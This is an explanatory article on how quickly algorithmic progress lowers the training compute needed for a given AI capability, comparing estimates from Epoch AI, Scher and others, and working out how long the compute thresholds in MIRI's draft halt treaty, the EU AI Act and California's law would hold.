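# Algorithmic progress and the verification of limits on AI research

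## What is algorithmic progress, and why does it matter to an AI halt?

Algorithmic progress is the decline in the amount of computing needed to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system of a given ability. It comes from better algorithms, data and training methods. As a result, a much smaller laboratory can train a model that only a rich company could have trained a few years earlier. This matters because legislators and treaty drafters have tended to state their limits on AI as amounts of computing. If the computing needed for a dangerous system keeps falling, a fixed limit becomes less effective.

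Algorithmic progress matters most for a halt, an international agreement that stops the development of more capable general AI systems. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted such an agreement. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They conclude that an agreement meant to last that long would have to limit research as well as chips.

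### Training compute and the laws built on it

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the computer performs in this process. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that runs at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would take a thousand of these chips a year, and in practice longer, since chips rarely reach their rated speed.

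A compute threshold is a legal limit stated in training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. MIRI's draft would forbid training runs above its threshold, unlike the Act and the order.

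Compute is a poor measure of danger, and Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy, but it is practical to use. A developer can easily estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. An outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning trade secrets. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise attributes the use of thresholds in law mainly to how easily they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

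Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in large, power-hungry data centres, that an owner can physically keep others away from a chip, and that a handful of firms dominate the key steps in making one. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher roughly estimated that one Nvidia H100 chip draws as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. He also guessed that about three factories make the central component of nearly all such chips, though he called this speculative. The H100 is now a common yardstick, and an "H100-equivalent" is an amount of hardware with the same computing speed.

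Large-scale training therefore leaves a physical trace, meaning an effect such as power use, heat or buildings that an outsider can observe without the actor's cooperation. Inspectors can also count the AI chips it uses. They can ask for monitored clusters, which are groups of chips that the owner declares to them and whose use they can check.

However, compute is only one of the inputs to AI progress. The usual list, the "AI triad", also includes algorithms and data, and all three require skilled people. Sastry and colleagues stress that chips are physical objects with a location, while algorithms and datasets are information, which is inherently hard to control because its holder can copy and share it while keeping the original.

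### The same compute, a better model

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, illustrates algorithmic progress by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. Epoch estimates that both took the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects.

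Part of the difference lies in how OpenAI built the models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token (a word or piece of a word). The newer model has 20.9 billion, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, and uses only 3.6 billion for any one token. Training compute is roughly proportional to the active parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so with GPT-3's training compute, a developer can train a model of the newer design on nearly fifty times as much text. The text has also changed, from raw web pages to heavily filtered data with added synthetic material aimed at the tasks developers care about. Epoch's author suspects that data accounts for most of the gains in the field, and therefore prefers the name "software progress". Some gains also come from work after the initial training run, such as refining a model for particular tasks. The second *International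 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from this later stage.

The comparison may overstate the newer model's efficiency. Developers often use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the usual way of counting compute leaves out what it took to train the stronger model. By that count, DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch cites, kept 97% of the capability of the original BERT language model with 3% of the compute. If gpt-oss-20b was also trained partly by distillation, some of its apparent efficiency comes from the compute used to train another model.

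To put a number on a gap like this one, researchers ask how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new score. They divide that by the compute the new methods actually used, and call the result the efficiency gain. From it they define

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and methods then become ten times as efficient as they were at signing. A training run at the cap now has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who counts operations would see no difference between this run and one at the cap in the treaty's first year.

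The formula is a simplification because it uses the same multiplier for the efficiency gain at every size of training run. Some new methods are scale-dependent improvements, whose efficiency gain grows with the size of the run. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appears to have been one when it replaced older recurrent networks. A developer limited to small runs benefits less from such a method than one who can train at full scale.

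A second complication, which matters more for a treaty, is that people tend to confuse two kinds of algorithmic progress. A MIRI post of December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, separates them. Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. It is fairly easy to measure from release dates, test scores and estimates of compute. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. It is much harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened if somebody in, say, 2012 had trained an enormous model with the methods of 2012. Nobody did, so researchers train families of small models with old methods and extrapolate.

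Catch-up progress has three advantages that frontier progress lacks. The stronger model can supply training data for its imitators, its existence proves that the goal is reachable, and the methods used to build it may leak. Frontier progress may still be very valuable if extra compute alone brings diminishing returns.

Under a halt, catch-up progress determines how soon a small group below the threshold could reproduce the best models that existed when states signed. If those models were already dangerous, reproducing them would be enough to defeat the agreement. Frontier progress determines whether anyone below the threshold could surpass them. Distillation helps much more with reproducing models than with surpassing them because, as Epoch notes, it reduces the compute needed for known capabilities without making higher ones possible at the same compute. A successful halt would also leave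 developers without new, stronger models to copy, so catch-up rates from years of open competition may overstate what a developer could manage under a halt. Nobody has data from a halt to test this.

### The argument for restricting research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for limiting more than chips. They reason that AI capabilities now rise through both more computing power and better algorithms, so if an agreement limits only one, AI can still advance through the other. The argument has five steps.

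1. The training compute needed for a given capability falls over time (estimates run from about threefold a year to tenfold and more).
2. A threshold fixed in FLOP therefore permits more capable models with each year that passes.
3. A cap on compute does not stop the fall, because researchers can go on finding better methods with the hardware they are still allowed, or with hardware too modest for anyone to notice.
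4. A halt that is meant to last must therefore limit research as well as compute.
5. Rival states will accept limits on research only if each can check that the other is keeping to them.

The argument needs every one of these steps, and the following sections test them in order. If requirements stopped falling, a fixed threshold would remain effective indefinitely. If they kept falling only because researchers have huge clusters to try out ideas on, a cap on compute might slow research by itself, and a separate ban would add little. A treaty body could also keep lowering the threshold as requirements fell. MIRI answers that the limit would eventually come down to the computers people have at home. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

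The argument also depends on what the threshold is used for. Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains erode a fixed threshold, but they want to use it as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. Tests of what a model can do would then help determine which safeguards it needs. They want regulators to update the threshold, and they see reasons to raise it as well as lower it. A filter can tolerate some erosion if regulators keep adjusting it. In a halt, the threshold is supposed to prevent the dangerous model from being built at all, so there may be no such model to test until the threshold has already failed.

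Even someone who grants the first four steps may doubt the last. A lasting halt may require a research ban that no state can verify, in which case the argument would count against the feasibility of a lasting halt. Scher said in his 2025 talk that verifying a research ban "looks pretty hard" and called it one of the weak points of the plan. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), he lists 28 possible mechanisms, from whistleblower rewards to automated review of code, and concedes that some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

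Three terms also come from that work. Restricted research is research that an agreement bans, and controlled research is research that it allows under supervision. A covert project is banned AI development that a state or group hides from inspectors. Covert projects make verification so difficult because inspectors may not know that there is anything to look for.

### Who wants a halt, and what governments have agreed

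Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, supervises those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence. Its upper limit on training is strict, since by its own figures DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a much shorter text calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Others would accept less strict measures. Heim and Koessler propose oversight of large models, and some who favour a pause think a short one might be enough, because AI systems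 could soon do much of the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough.

No international agreement in force in late 2026 restricts AI research. The closest thing to a negotiation is between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't imply a focus on superintelligence. The governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, which don't restrict AI development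 and include no verification or enforcement.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in China in November. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, while Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist, and suggested starting with transparency measures and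 building from there.

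## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The argument for restricting research starts from the claim that the training compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Researchers who have estimated the rate for language models all find a fall, but most central estimates range from threefold to twentyfold a year. Over three years, that compounds to a 27-fold reduction at the low end and an 8,000-fold reduction at the high end.

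Most of these estimates concern catch-up progress. Some researchers draw a line through the models that reach a fixed score with the least compute. Others fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and date.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The line method has four steps.

1. Choose a score on some test of capability.
2. Find the first model that reached it, and note how much compute its training took.
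3. Move forward in time, keeping each later model that reached the score with less compute than any model before it.
4. Plot the compute of these models against their release dates, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and draw the best-fitting straight line. Its slope gives the yearly fall.

Two Alibaba models illustrate the arithmetic. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the main run took about 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) = 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Aaron Scher, who used this pair as a check in his December 2025 post on catch-up progress, added 10% for later refinement to get 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About seven and a half months after releasing Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token. Scher put its training compute at 7.8 × 10²³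 FLOP, and it did better than the older model on tests.

fall in compute = (8.6 × 10²⁴) ÷ (7.8 × 10²³) ≈ 11

fall per year = 11^(12 ÷ 7.5) ≈ 46

This pair suggests a 46-fold fall per year in the training compute needed for a given capability. That may be an underestimate, since the newer model is also more capable. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens to complete one set of tests, while the older model needed 8.5 million. The extra compute for each use offsets some of the saving in training.

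Scher applied the method to the whole field, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models). He repeated the procedure at thresholds five points apart on the index. The compute needed fell 17-fold a year for a score of at least 30, 26-fold for at least 35, 30,000-fold for at least 45, and about twofold for at least 50.

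The median across thresholds was 16-fold a year, so the compute requirement halved every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of 57-fold, using weights he chose himself and giving none to thresholds of 50 and above, where he had little data. After considering other research, he settled on about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

The figure of 30,000 is not credible. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to score at least 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less compute by Epoch's estimate. The gap arose because Grok 3 used much more compute than that score required, not because the field became ten times as efficient in a week. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem with a later pair of models. OpenAI released GPT-5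 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year.

A line can also start too high because earlier models are missing. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index and is the first model in Scher's data to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Models trained with less compute had probably passed some of these thresholds earlier, but they lack either a score or a compute estimate. Errors in the compute figures for low-compute models distort the estimate even more, because the method selects the model that appears to have used the least compute. An early version of Scher's analysis put the fall at about 200-fold a year, but he then found that the database had the wrong compute figures for a couple of models.

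### Fitting a statistical model

The figure people quote most often, threefold a year, comes from a statistical model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published it in 2024 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They began with a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a model trained later counts as larger than an earlier model of the same size. They fitted the formula to models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast the effective quantities grew, and therefore how much compute later developers saved.

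This estimate is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later refinement stage in which developers now also train models to reason before answering.

Loss is also only loosely related to what a model can do, while benchmarks measure abilities directly but have short useful lives. Early models score near zero on hard tests, and recent ones score near 100% on easy tests. Ho and Denain's team dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that

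score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is now the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute F:

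C = k × ln F + b

The number k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of a developer's methods. To find k, they needed models that differ in compute but not in method, so they used three families from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family contains four models, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model and see how quickly it rose among the most capable ones. It rose by 0.297 a year, so

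fall per year = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The calculation also gives a rough estimate of frontier progress. If training compute had stayed constant, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units of capability a year, slightly more than half the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This estimate assumes the gain is the same at every scale of training, which the team did not have the data to test.

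The weak point of the estimate is k, which appears in the exponent, so small changes in it produce large changes in the answer. If b rises by 0.3 a year, the compute needed falls fourfold when k is 0.22, sixfold when it is 0.168, and twelvefold when it is 0.12. The three families disagree by about that much. LLaMA 2 alone implies a fourfold fall per year and LLaMA 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold fall, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. Their range, including the uncertainty within each family, runs from no fall to a 50-fold fall.

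They also estimated k from every model at once, whatever its methods, which gave falls of 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold. This probably overstates the effect of compute, since models with more compute tend to be newer and use better methods. An ordinary regression on both compute and release date gave a twentyfold fall, but the two effects are hard to separate because compute has risen over time.

Finally, the team tried the line method on their own scale and found a median fall of about tenfold. The results ranged from twofold to 400-fold and depended heavily on where they drew the boundaries of each capability band. Models with capabilities of 1.3–1.6 implied a 300-fold fall, but moving the band to 1.4–1.7 reduced this to tenfold. They considered the method unreliable because they had too little data, and put it in an appendix.

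Scher found that unconvincing because the preferred method takes its crucial number from only twelve models. His criticism is reasonable, but his own trend lines are based on even fewer models, between two and eight for most thresholds.

### The estimates side by side

Anson Ho, who led both statistical studies, collects most of these results in a February 2026 overview for Epoch AI. He adds one from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who also used a statistical model and found a threefold fall. Ho's own best guess is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, though he says he might give a different number on another day. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which lists the institute's work on the subject up to September 2026, has no newer estimate of the rate.

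| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5×–64× (95%, recalculated with newer data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | Mostly pre-training, models up to 2025 | Statistical model, k from three families | 6× | 1×–50× across families |
| Same study | Same | Statistical model, k from all models | 2.7×–3.5× | 1.1×–6.5× |
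| Same study | Same | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7×–40× (95%) |
| Same study | Same | Lines | 10× (median) | 2×–400× across bands |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3× | 2×–40× (95%) |
| Scher, December 2025 | Mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | Lines | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2× to 30,000× across thresholds |
| Scher, overall view | Last two years and the next one | Judgement | 20× | 2×–200× (80%) |
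| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, including post-training | Judgement | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, some show the spread between subsets of the data, and the two judgements are one person's degree of belief. Several rows rely on the same database of training compute, so they are not independent.

Agreement between figures can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates: Epoch's halving time of about eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold yearly gain from a paper called *Price of Progress*. The third does not independently confirm the other two, because it comes from the falling price of using AI models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. It is evidence about the cost of running a model, and the cost of training could fall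 at a quite different rate.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Data is scarce mainly because companies do not publish their training compute, and the missing models are often important ones. OpenAI's o1 would have been the earliest model to reach Grok 3's level of capability, and Scher thinks it plausibly used less compute. With o1 in the data, the line at that level would start lower and fall less steeply. Omissions can also make the decline look too slow, if the missing models came later and used little compute.

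Statistical models get around some of these gaps by making assumptions, one of which is plainly false. Ho concedes that an earlier paper of his assumed that the quality of methods depended only on the date, as though every laboratory were equally good at any given time. If the best laboratories also train the largest models, the formula attributes to compute some gains that came from skill. Parker Whitfill has argued that such errors could bias the estimates in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the one in Ho's paper.

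Progress in post-training is even harder to measure because there is very little public data on how much compute it uses, but its effects are large. Epoch AI's overview cites a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on GPQA and MATH, two benchmarks of science and mathematics questions. A dataset that ends in 2023 excludes this gain, while one that runs from 2023 to 2025 includes it and spreads it over two years, although it may have been a single jump that will not recur at the same pace.

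The choice of years also matters because progress may have sped up. Ho and Denain's team looked for a break in the trend of the most capable models and found one in April 2024, after which capability rose nearly twice as fast. But their detection method isn't very reliable, since it also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes newer models look more efficient than they are. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report results on with benchmarks they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. With a k of 0.168, that difference would make a model look about twice as compute-efficient as it is. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks the test could easily have missed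 a moderate effect.

Some of the disagreement is about whether to count distilled models. Ho and Denain's main estimate excludes models they knew were distilled. Scher includes them, arguing that developers who are catching up do use existing models to train new ones. The choice made little difference to the statistical estimate, which was about fivefold with the distilled models included.

### The dispute over Scher's estimate

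Scher described his analysis as quick and asked for criticism. One commenter argued that his result depended mostly on two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which many people believe made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Catching up with an inefficient model is easier than catching up with an efficient one, so a single rate that combines them isn't accurate for either kind. The commenter also thought the results varied too widely for the method to be credible. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, several thresholds gave rates above a billionfold a year, and one gave 2.65 × 10¹⁶.

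Scher had already recalculated every slope with one model left out at a time, which suggested that no single model was responsible. When he removed both disputed models and reran the analysis, the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the original objection had been mistaken, but pointed out that removing two models had still moved the mean quite a lot, and that probably only Grok 3 mattered. The median is more robust, so it is the better of Scher's two figures to quote.

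Scher replied that the spread of results undermined confidence in any particular number, but that even the low end was mostly above the threefold rate he had previously believed. The commenter agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress but expected Scher's method to overstate that progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and to have seen the questions, and they also use more compute on each answer. Scher accepted the points about benchmarks but saw reasoning as a real improvement in method, like the transformer.

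After a long argument about method, Scher and the commenter both made forecasts, starting from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek released it on 29 September 2025, it scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They forecast the least training compute a model would need to score 65 a year later. Scher's forecast was about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentyfold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The commenter's was about 3 × 10²³, a fall of nearly thirteenfold, with a narrower interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Their central forecasts differed by a factor of only 1.6.

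The date has now passed, but current scores cannot settle the question because Artificial Analysis has since rescaled its index, so a score of 65 no longer means what it did in 2025. Settling it would require running the old version of the index on newer models and having trustworthy compute estimates for those models.

### A controlled check on a small scale

Estimates from commercial models are all hard to interpret because developers change everything at once. The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest, holds most things fixed. Entrants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trains on a fixed set of web text. Every record comes with its code and training curves, so others can check it.

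In April, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records set by 36 contributors in the NanoGPT speedrun between May 2024 and March 2026. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time fell from 45 minutes to three minutes by January 2025. By March 2026 it was 85.56 seconds. In June an AI system from the company Recursive reduced it from 79.7 seconds to about 77. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives 77.5 seconds, and a post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) page gives 77.34.

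That is a 35-fold improvement in about 25 months, or more than fivefold a year, but most of it came early. From January 2025 to June 2026 the time fell by a factor of only 2.3, or about 1.8-fold a year. Early progress was faster largely because the contest began from a program modelled on GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so early entrants could adopt techniques that others had developed since.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) therefore spreads the gain over the whole period from 2019 to 2026, which gives a rate of about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held constant. Programmers can reduce the time a computation takes on a chip without reducing the number of operations (FLOP). But such improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, according to the same analysis, which used AI models to estimate the FLOP of each entry. Nearly all of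 the rest of the gain came from needing fewer operations.

Counting cleaner text and a better choice of how much of it to use raises the total gain since 2019 to around 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. The size of this addition is uncertain because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2. In a July note on the speedrun, METR (2026) mentions a 700-fold gain by some measures, which would be about 2.5-fold a year.

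Training costs provide a rough cross-check. Willison (2026) quotes figures from nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source project for training language models. OpenAI's original GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and by January 2026 nanochat could train a model with a better score for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, but part of it comes from cheaper hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the price of a given amount of computing fell about elevenfold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing by eleven leaves a fall of about 55-fold, or 1.8-fold a year, from everything else.

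Contest results can overstate progress, because entrants tune their programs to a single target. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, does not expect all of the tricks to work on larger models. The list of records also leaves out failed experiments. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes how three Yale students ran dozens of unsuccessful experiments before taking 0.6 seconds off the record in May 2026. But some inventions have spread well beyond the contest. For the speedrun, an entrant devised Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, and METR reports that other developers have since adopted it widely.

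The contest also excludes several ways commercial developers save compute. Entrants may not change the data, train on a stronger model's outputs or add a stage of post-training, and the model is far too small to benefit from methods that save compute only at scale. We should therefore expect a lower rate than the estimates for commercial models. The speedrun is good evidence that algorithms alone keep reducing the compute needed, by somewhat less than half each year at this size. It can't confirm a tenfold rate for the field as a whole, and if that rate is right, most of the saving comes from sources the contest excludes.

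## How long does a fixed compute threshold hold?

Given a rate of decline, we can work out how long a fixed threshold lasts, provided we know how far above it the danger lies. Suppose a dangerous capability takes R FLOP to train today, a treaty bans training runs above T FLOP, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement is R ÷ gᵗ. The threshold fails when that figure reaches T, so

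life of the threshold in years = log(R ÷ T) ÷ log(g).

MIRI's draft sets T at 10²⁴. If R starts at 10²⁷, it is 1,000 times T. If R then falls threefold per year, the threshold lasts log(1,000) ÷ log(3) ≈ 6.3 years. It lasts 3.0 years if R falls tenfold per year, 2.3 years at twentyfold and 1.7 years at sixtyfold. These rates cover most of the central estimates for language models.

A lower limit holds for longer, but not much longer. A threshold ten times lower lasts another 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, one year if tenfold, and less than seven months if sixtyfold.

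### What the formula assumes

Nobody knows R, and the gap of 1,000 is only an example. Developers can predict a large model's loss from smaller training runs, but loss is a poor guide to ability. The prediction also assumes that algorithms and data stay the same, as MIRI points out in a post explaining its thresholds. One commenter on the post thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, which is about 27 hours of computation on a single H100. In that case R is already below T, the formula gives a negative number, and the threshold fails before anyone signs. If R is a million times T, the threshold lasts six years at the tenfold rate.

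R is roughly known for a capability that already exists. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the draft allows, so a developer could lawfully train an equally capable model after about 15 months if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, or after about seven months if it improves tenfold a year.

The formula also assumes that g stays the same, and a halt might well change it. Most estimates of g measure catch-up progress, and the compute needed for a capability that no model has reached may fall more slowly. A cap on compute might also slow research, although *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests that only a very tight cap would slow it dramatically.

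That 2025 paper therefore recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks. If a halt did cut g from ten to three, the threshold in the example would last 6.3 years instead of 3.0.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. They worry more about jumps than about steady progress, because a jump might give states little warning that the threshold was failing.

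Some ways around a threshold don't appear in the formula. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several, including letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which can make it more capable without further training. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for its original training. To limit this workaround, the draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP for models that predate the agreement. But 10²³ is 1% of 10²⁵, so ordinary fine-tuning would remain legal for all but the largest existing models.

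### Two ways to fail

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a co-author of MIRI's draft, distinguishes two ways a compute threshold can fail. Dangerous training can fit under the legal limit, or it can fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A treaty body can respond to the first failure by lowering the limit, but that doesn't address the second, because someone who trains in secret can ignore the limit.

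The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored has 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues assume that it calculates with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's usual speed, and achieves half its rated performance. In a year it could then perform

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) × 0.5 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

That figure, 5 × 10²³, is half the draft's limit on training, so the two failures would come close together. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, it would drop from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ in less than four months, although the secret training run would then take another year.

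A violator may also have more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On the same assumptions, 100 hidden H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months and reach 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. A violator might also spread one training run over several small clusters in different places. The draft counts linked clusters as one, but inspectors would have to discover that they were linked.

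Both failures are hard to undo. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A treaty body acts too late if it lowers its threshold after someone has trained a dangerous model.

### Why MIRI chose 10²⁴ and 10²²

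MIRI chose a low limit mainly because R is unknown. It wanted people to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and it didn't know where that point was. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI therefore put the limit below the best models of 2025, although it didn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. At 2025 prices, a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

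The low limit also allows for the one or two years that MIRI imagined would pass before the agreement took effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at that point would match what took 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP when MIRI was writing, and much of the safety margin could already be gone.

A higher limit would be easier to enforce, because a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI gave this advantage less weight, though it concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

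Sixteen H100s would reach the lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, in about a week. MIRI wanted it high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far appeared harmless. Above it, a developer would have to submit its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. They would allow only methods on an approved list, in practice those that existed before the agreement.

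If the list works, nobody can lawfully use a new method in a run above 10²² FLOP, so progress made after signing becomes dangerous only when the requirement falls to that level. With R at 10²⁷ and the tenfold rate, the limit then holds for five years, compared with three without the list. MIRI describes the arrangement as two gambles: that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods known at signing, and that 10²² is not enough with whatever methods people discover illegally afterwards. However, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could apply new methods at up to 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so the second gamble also depends on finding hidden clusters.

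Existing laws have much higher thresholds. The EU's is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a commenter on MIRI's post noted that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, uses 10²⁶. The commenter suspected that political feasibility determined those figures, and warned that officials might find a limit of 10²⁴ extreme. This table gives the number of years until a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would fit under each limit.

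| Limit | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| MIRI's ban, 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
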